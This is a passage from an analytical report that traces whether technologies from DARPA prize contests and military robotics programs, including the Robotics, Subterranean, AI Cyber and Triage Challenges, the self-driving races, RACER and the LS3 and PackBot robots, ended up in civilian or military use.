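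No deployment of these robots at a disaster has been reported. This is fairly strong evidence that the famous robots were not deployed, because their makers would have had every reason to publicize it. The evidence is weaker for the less successful teams' robots, because those teams received little attention after 2015. A trial in an earthquake zone would not change the result, because only regular use counts as deployment.

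### A runner-up in an Army contest

IHMC, which came second in both the trials and the finals, still builds humanoids, most recently one called Alex. The Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy and Marine Corps, pays for the work, including research on exploring buildings and operating outdoors in cities. According to Local Pulse (2025), IHMC wants Alex and its successors to work where the risk to people is high, "from military scenarios to disaster response". IHMC has kept its civilian aim for more than ten years, but it now openly has a military one as well.

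In 2025 the Army launched xTechHumanoid, a prize contest for humanoid robots and their parts. The Army wanted "prototype militarized humanoids" that could work alongside soldiers, according to *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers* (Hepburn, 2025). It received 103 proposals and chose ten finalists, nine of which demonstrated their technology at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, on September 9 and 10, 2026.

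IHMC was one of the five winners, and its Alex was the only complete robot among their entries. The other four offered two power systems, touch sensors for robot fingers and software that turns an operator's commands into movements. Alex has 29 joints, and the Army drew attention to its ballistic protection, according to TechSpot's *US Army backs humanoid robot with ballistic protection for future battlefield missions* (2026). A robot in a damaged power plant would hardly need protection from bullets, so Alex is more clearly a military machine than Running Man was, even though IHMC still hopes to use it in disasters.

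The event was an Army trial of what the technology could do. No unit has put Alex into service. The prize for a winning robot was $75,000, and the winners could share up to $1.25 million in follow-on contracts. Even such a contract would normally pay for more development and testing.

The robots also fell well short of what the Army had asked for. The tests were set in a small-unit combat mission and covered skills such as checkpoint security, clearing obstacles and firefighting. Terrill (2026) reported in *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* that Robert Griffin, a senior researcher at IHMC, said each requirement on its own was beyond the state of the art. His example was a robot that could run at 28 miles an hour, carry 50 pounds and operate for 24 hours.

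Alex's link to the DARPA contest is also rather weak. Running Man was a Boston Dynamics robot with IHMC's software, while IHMC designed Alex itself and built it with Navy money. IHMC surely learned a lot from the contest, but it might have developed a similar robot anyway.

### A humanoid meant for war

Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, makes a humanoid robot, the Phantom MK-1. The company has promoted its robots for use in war from early on, though it also intends them for industrial work. Co-founder Mike LeBlanc, a former marine, has spoken of "a moral imperative to put these robots into war instead of soldiers". According to The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president's son*, Foundation has $24 million in research contracts with the Army, Navy and Air Force, partly to test whether humanoids can break into enemy positions.

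In February 2026 Foundation sent two Phantoms to Ukraine, where they carried supplies and did some scouting. The Next Web notes that the robots were tested but not deployed in combat, and no humanoid has fired a weapon in a war. The trials mostly exposed problems. Militarnyi's *U.S. Army Selects Five Winners in Humanoid Robot Competition* (2026) reported that the $150,000 robot could carry only about 20 kilograms, had a short battery life and poor water protection, and easily broke down or lost its balance. A unit the company showed to the BBC could not get up after a fall, according to Humanoid.guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles*.

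Foundation is more optimistic. It told Euronews' *When could humanoid robots go to war?* (2026) that humanoids may become weapons by 2027.

The Phantom is a company's product, not a defense program, so it does not belong in the comparison group, but it is a useful contrast. DARPA presented its contest as disaster relief and Foundation has talked openly about war, yet the humanoids in both cases have got no further than trials, most likely because two-legged robots are still expensive and unreliable. The ground robots that armies use have wheels, tracks or four legs. Pratt, who now runs the Toyota Research Institute, thinks humanoids are advancing as their AI improves but warns of hype, according to the institute's *Humanoid Robots Hit a Turning Point as Their Brains Catch Up*.

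The two cases also have a business link. Foundation inherited some of its military contracts when it bought Boardwalk Robotics, which eWeek's *Meet 'Alex'* describes as IHMC's commercial partner. The link is too loose to count the Phantom as a result of DARPA's contest, but it shows how easily companies and contracts can move from a field that began with disaster relief into military work.

### Coding the case

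The DARPA Robotics Challenge belongs in the civilian row, and its aim was a shared mission.

| Robot | Link to the contest | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The finalists' own robots | Direct | No documented deployment |
| Electric Atlas | New machine from the same company | On the market, regular use not established |
| Alex | New machine from the same institute | Army trial |

The outcome is "none" for both civilian and military use. If the electric Atlas did regular factory work, the civilian result would change, but only through the weaker kind of lineage, and factory work is not the benefit DARPA named. If the Army bought Alex for regular use, the military result would change in the same way. Both are possible, because the contest began only 14 years ago and DARPA's technologies have often taken up to twenty years to reach the field.

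## What became of later contests with civilian aims?

DARPA never held a second Robotics Challenge, but it has since run three other prize contests with stated civilian aims. The Subterranean Challenge (2018–2021) was for robots that explore tunnels and caves, the AI Cyber Challenge (2023–2025) for software that finds and repairs security flaws, and the Triage Challenge (2023–2026) for drones and robots that find and assess the injured. The AI Cyber Challenge has the clearest result so far. Civilians regularly use software that came out of it, and no military user is on record.

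### The Subterranean Challenge

A robot underground has no satellite navigation, often has no light, and loses radio contact after a few bends. It has to map its surroundings with laser scanners and cameras while working out its position on the map. The same robots could help fire brigades in subway fires and collapsed mines, and armies in enemy tunnels.

The stated aim of the DARPA SubT Challenge covered both civilian and military users. Demaitre (2020), in *Coordinated Robotics wins Cave Circuit Virtual Competition in DARPA SubT Challenge*, described the goal as robots that explore dangerous environments "for first responders and the U.S. military". Our coding of the aim is provisional because this is a journalist's wording from the middle of the contest, and DARPA may have put it differently at launch.

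DARPA hid objects such as backpacks, cell phones and mannequins representing survivors. Teams scored a point for each object they identified correctly and located to within five meters. Only one person per team could direct the robots during a run. Separate rounds in tunnels, urban spaces and caves preceded a final that combined all three. Teams could compete with real robots or in a simulation.

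The urban round took place in February 2020 in an unfinished nuclear power plant in Washington State. Team CoSTAR, led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, won. But teams with DARPA funding could not yet take prize money, so the $500,000 went to CTU-CRAS-NORLAB, a self-funded team that had scored 10 points, Oitzman reported.

The final followed in September 2021 in a former limestone mine in Louisville, Kentucky. The two best teams, CERBERUS and Australia's CSIRO Data61, each found 23 of 40 objects in an hour, and CERBERUS won the $2 million first prize on a tie-breaker. Demaitre reports in *Team CERBERUS and Team Dynamo Win DARPA Subterranean Challenge Final Event* that Team Dynamo won the simulated contest. Walking robots had improved more than any other type, and ANYmal, a four-legged Swiss model, helped CERBERUS win.

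DARPA expected the contest's benefits to come as much from the people who took part as from their machines. Timothy Chung, who managed the contest, told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that the confidence teams gained might be what they needed "to go start a company, or create a lab". A Seattle Fire Department captain said at the same event that he could hardly wait to see the technology come into the open, but the known customers are industrial companies, not fire departments.

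Two of these companies had belonged to leading teams. Emesent, which grew out of Australia's national research agency and competed on the CSIRO Data61 team, sells a laser scanner that mines use to map places too dangerous for people. Flyability, a Swiss member of CERBERUS, sells drones for inspecting tanks and boilers. Their sales show that a civilian market exists for this kind of robot. But the work behind both companies' products began before the contest, so the sales are little evidence of what DARPA's money added. CERBERUS also included a defense contractor, Sierra Nevada Corporation, through which the armed forces could easily have obtained the technology, but it is not publicly known whether they did.

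The best-known company to come out of the contest is Field AI, which Ali Agha founded in California in 2023. Agha had led CoSTAR, the team that finished fifth in the final. Field AI sells software that lets robots from different makers find their way through unfamiliar places without a map or satellite navigation. When it announced $405 million in new funding in August 2025, it said that customers were using its software in construction, energy, manufacturing, urban delivery and inspection. These are all civilian uses, but the company might not have mentioned any military ones.

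CoSTAR is connected to Field AI through Agha and what the team learned. It is unclear whether the product contains any of the contest's code, so this is the weakest kind of link. Checking progress on a building site is also a rather different use from helping first responders, which was the justification for the contest.

### How the AI Cyber Challenge worked

In 2023, DARPA launched a contest for cyber reasoning systems, which are programs that search other software for security flaws and try to repair them without human help. The contest focused on open-source software, whose code anyone may read, copy and change. Shortly before the final, DARPA (2025) said that this software "underpins critical infrastructure such as hospitals, power plants, and water systems".

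That wording also postdates the launch, but it fits how the contest was organized. DARPA ran it with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a civilian agency that contributed $20 million, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. The named beneficiaries are civilian, but armed forces also need secure software and often run the same open-source programs. The aim is therefore best coded as a shared mission.

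Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the final using the organizers' database and the finalists' code. Several of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, so they are well informed but not neutral. They report that seven finalists, chosen from 42 teams, ran their systems for about 143 hours without human intervention. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for using large language models.

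The organizers copied the way that open-source developers work. Sometimes a system had to check a whole program, as if for a new release, and sometimes only a recent change. It could then submit four kinds of result:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that proves the flaw exists, for example by crashing the program | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that removes the flaw and leaves the program working | 3 to 6 |
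| A judgment on whether someone else's security alert is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle that links the results belonging to one flaw | −7 to 7 |

Early submissions earned the most, and the value fell by half toward the deadline. Wrong submissions lowered a team's total.

These rules favored repair over attack, giving three times as many points for patching a flaw as for proving it existed. In DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge (2014–2016), the systems had also built attacks against their opponents' software. The stated aim of the new contest therefore influenced what teams had to build, as it had in the Robotics Challenge.

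Its influence on the choice of software was more limited. Zhang and colleagues report that the organizers began with a list of programs critical to infrastructure and health care. Three of the 24 programs in the final tally were made specifically for health care, two of them for handling medical images. None of the three contained a planted flaw, so they could be used only to search for unknown flaws. The planted flaws were in general-purpose software that hospitals also use, such as tools for reading PDF files or transferring data.

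### What the cyber systems found

The final of August 2025 went much better than the semifinal a year earlier.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) originally gave the number of planted flaws as 70, and some accounts still use the lower percentages based on that figure. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11 of them. Team Atlanta won $4 million, the New York security firm Trail of Bits won $3 million, and Theori, an American and South Korean company, won $1.5 million.

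DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared it with the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is too generous because a single flaw could count as several tasks. According to the slides in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a "task" could be a proof, a patch, an assessment or a bundle. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws they found, planted or real. That figure is higher partly because seven teams were searching for the same flaws. Neither figure includes the two years of work that went into the systems.

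Four of the seven teams published their systems on the day of the awards, and DARPA said the other three would follow within weeks, along with the contest's test problems and data. The release terms allow anyone to use the systems, including armies and criminals. Before the final, DARPA said it intended the systems to be able to analyze "any open source or private code base" after the contest.

### Who uses the cyber systems

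DARPA and ARPA-H offered the finalists another $1.4 million to try their systems on important real software. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database program SQLite, and had earned $830,000. The teams carried on after the payments stopped. The paid work alone would be weak evidence of adoption, because the government was paying up to $10,000 per project.

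Theori has gone furthest commercially, selling the services of its system, Xint, to businesses that want their products checked. Trail of Bits works with the Department of Health and Human Services, ARPA-H's parent department, to find flaws in medical devices. This work is very close to the stated aim, but the firm had to build an entirely new system for it because the contest used readable source code and the software in such devices is usually available only as machine code. According to a summary on the developer site daily.dev, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has set up a team to maintain the published systems.

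Operators of power plants and waterworks have been slower to adopt the technology. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had agreements with "fewer than five" critical infrastructure organizations. Some operators did not understand how the technology would work in their plants, some thought their own security staff were enough, and others could not get permission. Developers and maintainers of shared software have benefited most, while hospitals and utilities benefit mostly by installing the repaired versions.

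Newer general-purpose models may also make the contest's systems obsolete. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview does similar work, though the company restricted it in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. The finalists say their tools cost far less to run, which is plausible, but they have an interest in saying so.

None of these accounts names a military user. The armed forces run Linux and benefit from every repair to it, but so does almost everyone with a computer, so that alone should not count as using the systems. A more serious possibility is that an intelligence agency has downloaded one of the systems to look for flaws it can exploit. The agency would not have to disclose this and would have good reason to keep it secret.

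### Coding the two finished contests

Both contests belong in the civilian row, and both aims were shared missions.

| Contest | Civilian use | Military use | Lineage of the civilian use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subterranean Challenge | Yes, with low confidence | None documented | Weak: people and companies |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Yes | None documented | Fairly strong: the finalists' own systems |

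A stricter coder could reasonably enter "none" for the Subterranean Challenge, since the mining and inspection products might exist without it. The result for the AI Cyber Challenge is more certain, because the finalists still use their systems and at least one sells the service. Its entry for military use is the most likely to be wrong, because anyone can easily obtain the software in secret.

### The Triage Challenge

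In November 2022, DARPA announced a contest to help medical personnel respond to mass casualty incidents "in complex military and civilian settings", and gave combat, accidents, natural disasters and attacks on gatherings as examples (DARPA, 2022). The contest was about triage, the sorting of injured people by how urgently they need treatment. Medics normally do this by hand, one person at a time, which takes too long when there are dozens of casualties.

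The call for proposals appeared a day later. In it, DARPA (2022) wrote of "both civilian and military settings", so the order of the two words probably means nothing. DARPA offered about $2.25 million to each team it funded to work with real robots. It mainly wanted "signatures", patterns in sensor data that reveal an injury, rather than new robots or sensors. For example, a camera can pick up a pulse from slight changes in skin color. In a second competition, teams used hospital records to predict which patients would need life-saving treatment.

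The robots had to assess people without touching them or moving any rubble. Actors and mannequins served as the casualties. The first event, in September 2024, had both military and civilian scenarios.

The second event took place in Perry, Georgia, in the fall of 2025. Both of its main scenarios, the crash of a C-130 military transport plane and a nighttime ambush on a convoy, had a military side. DART, a team from the research organization Battelle, came first with 728 points, and the University of Maryland's RoboScout came second with 630, according to DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events*. As in the Subterranean Challenge, teams with DARPA funding could not win money before the final, so the $300,000 prize went to third-place Coordinated Robotics, which had won the virtual cave round in 2020.

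Four teams also took part in a separate trial with US Army medics. The University of Maryland's *UMD's Team RoboScout Delivers Again* calls it the first test of its kind. The medics used a mobile phone to follow the casualties that RoboScout's drones had found, while the team's robot dogs called out to the medics through speakers and listened for replies. After the event, DARPA (2025) wrote that the contest was meant to turn research into applications for "military and national security needs", though it also mentioned civilian crises.

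The Army lent medics to the contest and, under DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026), jointly owns with DARPA the data on which teams trained their systems to recognize injuries. Under the same rules, teams may not share or reuse the data. A team that wants to develop a product for ambulance services may therefore have to collect new data first, which is slow and expensive for severe injuries.

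The final took place in November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in Texas. In the main event, machines worked with medics. Half of that event's score was for locating casualties quickly and sorting them. Another fifth depended on how many severely injured people the medics treated in time, and the rest on choosing the right people to evacuate. This tested usefulness better than the Robotics Challenge did, because a capable robot that got in the medics' way would have scored badly.

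RoboScout won the $1.5 million grand prize in the DARPA Triage Challenge. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) describes a scene in which a tornado had just hit an open-air market and left 54 casualties. Some were trapped in collapsed buildings and basements, some were slumped over in cars, and others wandered around asking for help. RoboScout searched for them with drones it had built and three Spot robots, four-legged machines from Boston Dynamics.

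It is too early to code the outcome. DARPA's results usually take five to twenty years to appear, so a first check would make sense in 2028 and a final one in 2043.

| Outcome | What would count |
|---|---|
| Civilian use | An ambulance service, fire brigade or hospital regularly uses a system or algorithm from the contest |
| Military use | Medics in any country's armed forces regularly use one |
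| Both | Each of these happens, even if the products differ |
| None | By 2043, the technology has got no further than trials and purchases for testing |

Some cases will be hard to classify. A fire brigade's purchase of a Spot robot would count only if the robot carried a team's triage software, because Spot is older than the contest. If National Guard medics used such a system after a real tornado, they would count as a military user under the rules, even though the system would be doing what DARPA had promised civilians. Companies may also apply the results to either military or civilian work. Team Chiron, which reached the final round according to Targeted News Service, includes both Lockheed Martin, the largest US weapons maker, and a medical school that treats civilians.

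### Surgery on the battlefield and at home

Jeremy Pamplin, the retired Army doctor who manages the Triage Challenge, also runs DARPA's new Surgical Competition. It offers $3.5 million for robots that assist trauma surgeons and eventually operate alone. Teams will compete in March 2027.

DARPA's *Surgical* page is more openly military than the Triage announcement, which presented soldiers and civilians as equal beneficiaries. It begins with the shortage of surgeons in "large-scale combat operations or mass casualty events" and promises soldiers the best possible care on the battlefield. The civilian benefit comes second, as a "profound impact on civilian healthcare", for example in remote areas and national emergencies. Both contests still go in the civilian row.

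An outsider can predict little from either announcement about how the technology will be used. The new announcement, for example, would fit a robot surgeon in a military field hospital as well as one in a rural clinic.

DARPA has also started a similar effort with a plainly military purpose, which could later serve as a comparison. In May 2026 it began looking for small robots that could link up to drag wounded troops to safety, inject drugs and form splints around broken limbs (Peck, 2026, *DARPA launches search for robot medics to treat battlefield casualties*). If ambulance crews end up using those robots as often as they use the results of the Triage Challenge, the mention of civilians in 2022 will not have helped predict how the technology was used.

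## Where did robots and vehicles funded for war end up?

This section compares programs that had openly military aims with the rescue and triage contests. If the military programs' results reach civilians as often as the contests' results do, outsiders can infer little about who will use a technology from a funder's promise of civilian benefits.

Three types of machines have a long enough history to trace. DARPA wanted driverless vehicles for supply convoys, walking robots to carry soldiers' packs, and small tracked robots that troops could send into buildings ahead of them. All three now have civilian users, but only the small tracked robots have clearly been in regular military service. These cases show that technology funded for a military aim can still reach civilians, but because they are famous, they can't show how often that happens.

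### A third of all combat vehicles

In *Public Law 106-398* (2000), the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2001, Congress set a goal for the armed forces to field enough unmanned technology that "by 2015, one-third of the operational ground combat vehicles are unmanned" (quoted in DARPA, 2006). It also set a similar goal for long-range strike aircraft, with a deadline of 2010.

The act covered "remotely controlled" technology, so a tank that a soldier steered from a distance would have counted. In 2003 DARPA decided to use its new authority to award cash prizes on a harder problem, vehicles that would drive themselves, and it cited the 2015 goal as a reason. The law that authorized the prizes required the results to have potential military uses. According to DARPA (2014), the vehicles' long-term purpose was to replace people in dangerous operations such as supply convoys.

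By the third contest, in 2007, the war in Iraq had made this purpose more urgent. Route Fifty's *Drive time* (2007) reported that about half of the US soldiers killed there so far had died in attacks on vehicles.

### The races of 2004, 2005 and 2007

| Contest | Course | Starters | Finishers | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert, California to Nevada | 15 | 0 | None; the best vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon, went about 7.5 miles |
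| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert, Nevada | 23 | 5 | Stanford, in 6 hours 53 minutes |
| November 2007 | About 60 miles in a mock city, California | 11 | 6 | Carnegie Mellon |

In DARPA's first race, one vehicle hit a fence, another went into reverse when it came to some sagebrush, and several barely moved. Nobody won the $1 million prize. DARPA announced a second race the next day and later doubled the prize.

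For the 2005 race, DARPA chose a route that resembled a military supply run, with tunnels, more than 50 sharp turns and a narrow mountain pass with a sheer drop on one side. The teams learned the exact route only two hours before the start. Stanford's winning car, Stanley, was a Volkswagen with five laser range finders, a camera and radar on its roof. Most vehicles were mechanically able to finish, so the race mainly tested whether their software could tell passable ground from obstacles. Four vehicles finished within the ten-hour limit. A fifth, the Oshkosh Truck Corporation's large military truck TerraMax, stopped at sunset and finished the next day.

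The third race, the Urban Challenge, took place on a former air base. The robots had to merge, park, wait their turn at intersections and make U-turns at roadblocks, among 30 cars driven by professionals. DARPA reported that the cars from Cornell and MIT bumped into each other at low speed, and that officials stopped TerraMax just before it drove into a building. Stanford's car finished a minute before Carnegie Mellon's, but DARPA also scored the cars on how well they followed California's driving rules, and Carnegie Mellon won the $2 million.

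DARPA had a military reason for moving the contest to city streets, since soldiers also drive in cities. But a car that obeys California's traffic rules is much more like a taxi than a supply truck in a war zone.

### From the races to Waymo

Google started a self-driving car project in 2009 and staffed it largely with people from the contests. Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team, ran the project. Its staff included Chris Urmson, who had been technical director of Carnegie Mellon's team, and Anthony Levandowski, who had entered a self-driving motorcycle that did not get past the qualifying round in 2005. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016, and its cars now carry paying passengers in several US cities without a human driver.

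People from the same group co-founded three of Waymo's rivals. Urmson left to co-found Aurora, which develops driverless trucks. Kyle Vogt, who had worked on a vehicle for the first race as a student at MIT, co-founded Cruise. General Motors bought the robot taxi company and later shut it down. Bryan Salesky, from Carnegie Mellon's 2007 team, co-founded Argo AI, which closed in 2022.

A sensor from the 2005 race also ended up in civilian cars. Most of the laser scanners, or lidars, in that race could scan only a thin slice of the scene. Team DAD, from Morgan Hill in California, built one with 64 lasers that spun to scan in every direction. The team's vehicle stopped after 26 miles, and in 2006 DARPA reported only that Team DAD was looking for military customers. The team's company, Velodyne, developed the sensor into a product. Five of the six cars that finished the 2007 race carried it,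 and so did Google's first self-driving cars. Waymo has since designed its own lidars.

DARPA's money is hard to trace in either path. Its 2005 rules barred teams from charging their costs to government contracts, so the agency paid for the race and the prize, about $9.8 million in all, but not for the sensor. It did fund some of the teams in 2007. Waymo mostly gained people who had learned to make a car drive itself in the contests, which is the weakest kind of connection to the funding.

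Researchers in Germany and at Carnegie Mellon had already driven cars largely by computer on public roads in the 1990s. Somebody would probably have built a robot taxi without DARPA's contests, though perhaps years later. DARPA conceded in 2014 that the contests' effects were not easy to quantify.

In a technical paper that DARPA attached to its 2006 report, Stanford's team said it hoped its research would make driving safer. This described what followed better than anything DARPA wrote about convoys. Researchers' own hopes do not count as stated aims, but here they would have helped an outsider predict how the technology would be used, and so would the teams' sponsors. Stanford's main sponsors included Volkswagen and Android, a software company that Google bought in 2005. General Motors sponsored Carnegie Mellon.

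### What became of the 2015 goal

The armed forces missed the target by a wide margin. The Army had planned to meet much of it through Future Combat Systems, a huge modernization program that began in 2003 and included several robotic vehicles. According to a GAO timeline, the Army deferred the heavy armed vehicle in 2007 and canceled the transporter and a mine-clearing version in 2009. It planned a replacement for the light armed vehicle in 2010, then canceled the replacement in 2011, along with the navigation system meant to steer all the vehicles.

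These vehicles were plainly meant for military use, but they reached neither soldiers nor civilians. Few people remember them, so including them helps correct the impression left by the famous cases.

Heidi Shyu, who ran the Army's purchasing, called the one-third target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says*. The Army had found ground robots useful for some jobs, such as dealing with roadside bombs. In an article republished by Innovation Toronto, the reporter John Markoff also blamed spending cuts. He found it ironic that the military had fallen behind, because the commercial cars grew out of DARPA-sponsored research.

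Some technology from the contests moved toward the armed forces. Oshkosh installed its TerraMax system in an Army supply truck with a 16.5-ton payload and demonstrated it in Arizona in January 2006, three months after the race. In 2014 DARPA listed Oshkosh and TORC Robotics, one of the six finishers of the Urban Challenge, as developers of self-driving vehicles for the Marine Corps. Ten years after the first race, the military had prototypes and Google had a fleet of test cars, but neither had a driverless vehicle in regular service.

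### RACER and the return to the military

Driverless cars on city streets rely on lane markings, detailed maps and satellite navigation, but a military vehicle may have none of these. In 2021 DARPA started Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency (RACER), a program on off-road driving. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) presents the program as fulfilling the promise of the first desert race.

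RACER produced software, training data and neural networks that can drive any vehicle with suitable sensors. The software predicts what lies beyond its sensors' range, much as a driver assumes that a road continues over a hill, and slows the vehicle when the evidence is unclear. According to Stuart Young, who managed the program, engineers can retrain it for new terrain in a day, while earlier systems took weeks.

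Army units tried the vehicles in the fall of 2025. In October, engineers at Fort Hood, Texas, used a heavy RACER vehicle with a rocket that throws an explosive line across a minefield to clear a path. In November, a cavalry regiment sent smaller vehicles on long reconnaissance trips during an exercise in California. Young said robots could do the work of scouts who now have to go 12 or 15 kilometers into enemy territory.

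DARPA ends its account of RACER with an appeal to private investors and suggests agriculture, construction, mining and transportation as markets. It made these suggestions as the program was ending, so they do not count as a stated aim. A coder who counted them would reclassify RACER from military to civilian five years after its launch.

DARPA names two companies that grew out of the program. One of them, Field AI, also grew out of the Subterranean Challenge, a contest with a partly civilian aim. Since both programs can reasonably be credited with Field AI, its civilian customers are not evidence of whether a civilian aim makes civilian use more likely.

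### Overland AI

The other company is Overland AI. Its co-founder and chief executive, Byron Boots, is a professor at the University of Washington who had been teaching small radio-controlled cars to drive. Scientists from the Army Research Laboratory approached him at a conference in 2018 because they thought the work could be useful for off-road military vehicles, according to the U.S. Army's *Army partnerships prepare academia for industry success in ground autonomy* (2026). The laboratory gave Boots and his students sensors, software and data from rough terrain. It describes this work as "fundamental research".

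Boots then led a team in RACER and co-founded Overland in 2022. The founders write in *Overland AI Is the First Ground Autonomy Company* (Boots, Bonk and colleagues, 2026) that what they built for RACER "formed the foundation" of the company's software. The link to RACER is therefore strong, although it rests on the founders' word. They have little reason to exaggerate the government's role, except that DARPA's name probably helps them sell to the military.

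In 2024, the Army and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave Overland an $18.6 million contract for work on a robotic combat vehicle. In August 2025, the Army split about $15.5 million among Overland and two competitors, Forterra and Scout AI, according to *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* (John, 2025). Each company was to make the Army's light infantry vehicles drive themselves, and soldiers were to evaluate the vehicles in May 2026. ASDNews (2026) reported another Army contract for Overland, worth $2 million, in January 2026. *Overland AI Raises $100 Million to Help Boost Military Robot Use* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that Overland raised the money from investors in early February, partly to double its manufacturing capacity.

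The company's first production order came in June 2026, when the Marine Corps agreed to pay $19.7 million for more than a dozen vehicles and their software. The vehicles will support crews that shoot down enemy drones, according to *Marine Corps inks first contract for autonomous ground vehicle production* (Williams, 2026). Boots told reporters that at first they will only bring the crews supplies. The first job of a vehicle descended from RACER will therefore be the one DARPA had in mind in 2004.

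In October, Overland unveiled the vehicle, IBEX, which can carry 2,000 pounds and power other equipment (Schlosser, 2026, *Overland AI unveils IBEX, a new autonomous ground vehicle*). By then the contract had grown to $25 million, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The First Robot Contract* (2026), an article for investors.

Deliveries will not begin until early 2027, so the vehicles have not been deployed yet. The order, for about a dozen vehicles, is also very small compared with the goal of 2000. GeekWire reported that the Marine Corps placed a larger order the same month, worth $92 million, with Oshkosh as the main contractor. Oshkosh had taken part in all three of DARPA's races, but Forterra is supplying the self-driving system for this order.

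Overland also hopes its vehicles will have civilian uses. In early 2026 it announced that California's forestry and fire department, CAL FIRE, had tried two of them for carrying food, water and batteries to firefighters. Stephanie Bonk, the company's president, told GeekWire that the founders had always seen the technology as dual-use but were demonstrating this for the first time. The test took place at Camp Pendleton, a Marine Corps base. If CAL FIRE bought the vehicles for regular use, technology from a program with a military aim would have reached emergency services, which has not happened with the DARPA Robotics Challenge.

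### The robot mules

American soldiers on foot often carry more than 100 pounds of equipment, and wheeled vehicles cannot follow them everywhere. In 2003 DARPA began funding BigDog, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, the company that later made Atlas.

BigDog weighed about 75 kilograms. According to Scientific American, the early version put a foot down, measured how its body had moved, compared this with its intended position and corrected the difference with the next step. It did not use cameras or lasers to work out where it was. In demonstrations, it climbed slopes of up to 35 degrees, walked through snow and carried up to 150 kilograms, according to DARPA.

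Its successor was the Legged Squad Support System (LS3), a larger machine for squads of soldiers or marines. DARPA's *LS3* states an entirely military aim, to reduce the load on troops who travel on foot. The robot was supposed to carry 400 pounds for 20 miles and recharge the squad's batteries on the way (Cronk, 2012). It met part of this goal. DARPA's *LS3 Pack Mule* records that it carried 400 pounds and followed squad members over rough ground.

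The Marine Corps tested LS3 and gave up on it at the end of 2015, mainly because its gasoline engine was too loud for marines on patrol. A spokesman for the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab, which had run the tests, called it "a loud robot that's going to give away their position", as quoted in Space Daily's *US Marine Corps rules out robotic dog mule*. LS3 was also hard to repair in the field and hard to fit into a patrol.

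By then, Boston Dynamics had a quieter, electrically powered robot called Spot, which Marines looked over at the Robotics Challenge finals in June 2015 (Darrow, 2015, *Why the Marines Don't Want Google's Robot Soldiers in Combat*). But this Spot could carry only about 40 pounds, and it could not follow people or find its way over difficult ground as LS3 could, according to Discover's *Walking Military Robots Stumble Toward the Future*. That capacity was too small to solve the problem for a squad whose members carry 100 pounds each.

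Engineers could have made a quieter LS3 or a stronger Spot with more money and time. The Marine Corps decided not to wait, and the technology went to customers who did not mind a small payload.

### What Spot does now

Space Daily reported that LS3 and the early Spot came out of the same $32 million DARPA contract. The Spot that customers can buy today is a later, smaller design with electric motors in its legs instead of hydraulics. It went on general sale in 2020, after Boston Dynamics had passed from Google to the Japanese investor SoftBank. The commercial Spot is therefore best described as a new machine from the same company, based on what it learned from its military work.

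Most of Spot's users are industrial. Energy companies and factories send it on inspection rounds, where it reads gauges, listens for leaks and looks for overheating parts with a thermal camera. It can climb stairs, so it can patrol a plant laid out for people, and it only has to carry a camera and a few sensors for this job.

Nuclear sites use Spot for similar work in places with high radiation. One is Sellafield in England, which stores and cleans up much of Britain's nuclear waste. Another is Fukushima Daiichi, where the plant's operator has used Spot to take images and measure radiation during the cleanup. The accident there prompted the DARPA Robotics Challenge, but the robot used in this cleanup work is a descendant of the robot mules.

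Police forces have bought Spot to look inside buildings where a suspect may be armed and to examine suspicious packages. New York's police returned their first one in 2021 after public protests, then bought two more in 2023. In 2024, a man barricaded in a house shot and disabled one used by the Massachusetts State Police. Police count as civilian users, though people worried about armed robots may see little difference between police and army use.

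There is less evidence of use by armed forces. Trainee officers at the French military academy of Saint-Cyr tested Spot in combat exercises in 2021. Other military units may have bought it for inspections or bomb disposal without announcing it. Robot dogs patrol some US air bases, but the best-known ones are made by another company, Ghost Robotics, and have no documented link to LS3.

### PackBot

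DARPA's Tactical Mobile Robotics program, which began in the late 1990s, was intended to give soldiers in cities a small robot to send ahead of them into buildings and tunnels. The program funded iRobot, a company founded by MIT roboticists, which built PackBot, a tracked robot that one person can carry. Two extra tracks at the front work like flippers that let it climb stairs and turn itself over when it lands on its back.

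PackBot's first emergency was a civilian one, the collapse of the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001. John Blitch, an Army officer who had managed the DARPA program, had become interested in rescue robots after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. He was setting up the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue when the towers fell, and he brought several teams to New York with robots, including PackBot prototypes. Smaller robots from another maker did most of the searching in the rubble because they fit into narrower gaps. The robots found human remains but no survivors.

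The program had a military aim, but its manager had a strong interest in disaster relief, and its robots were used at a disaster site before they were used in a war. The disaster work was an emergency trial of prototypes, so it would not count as deployment.

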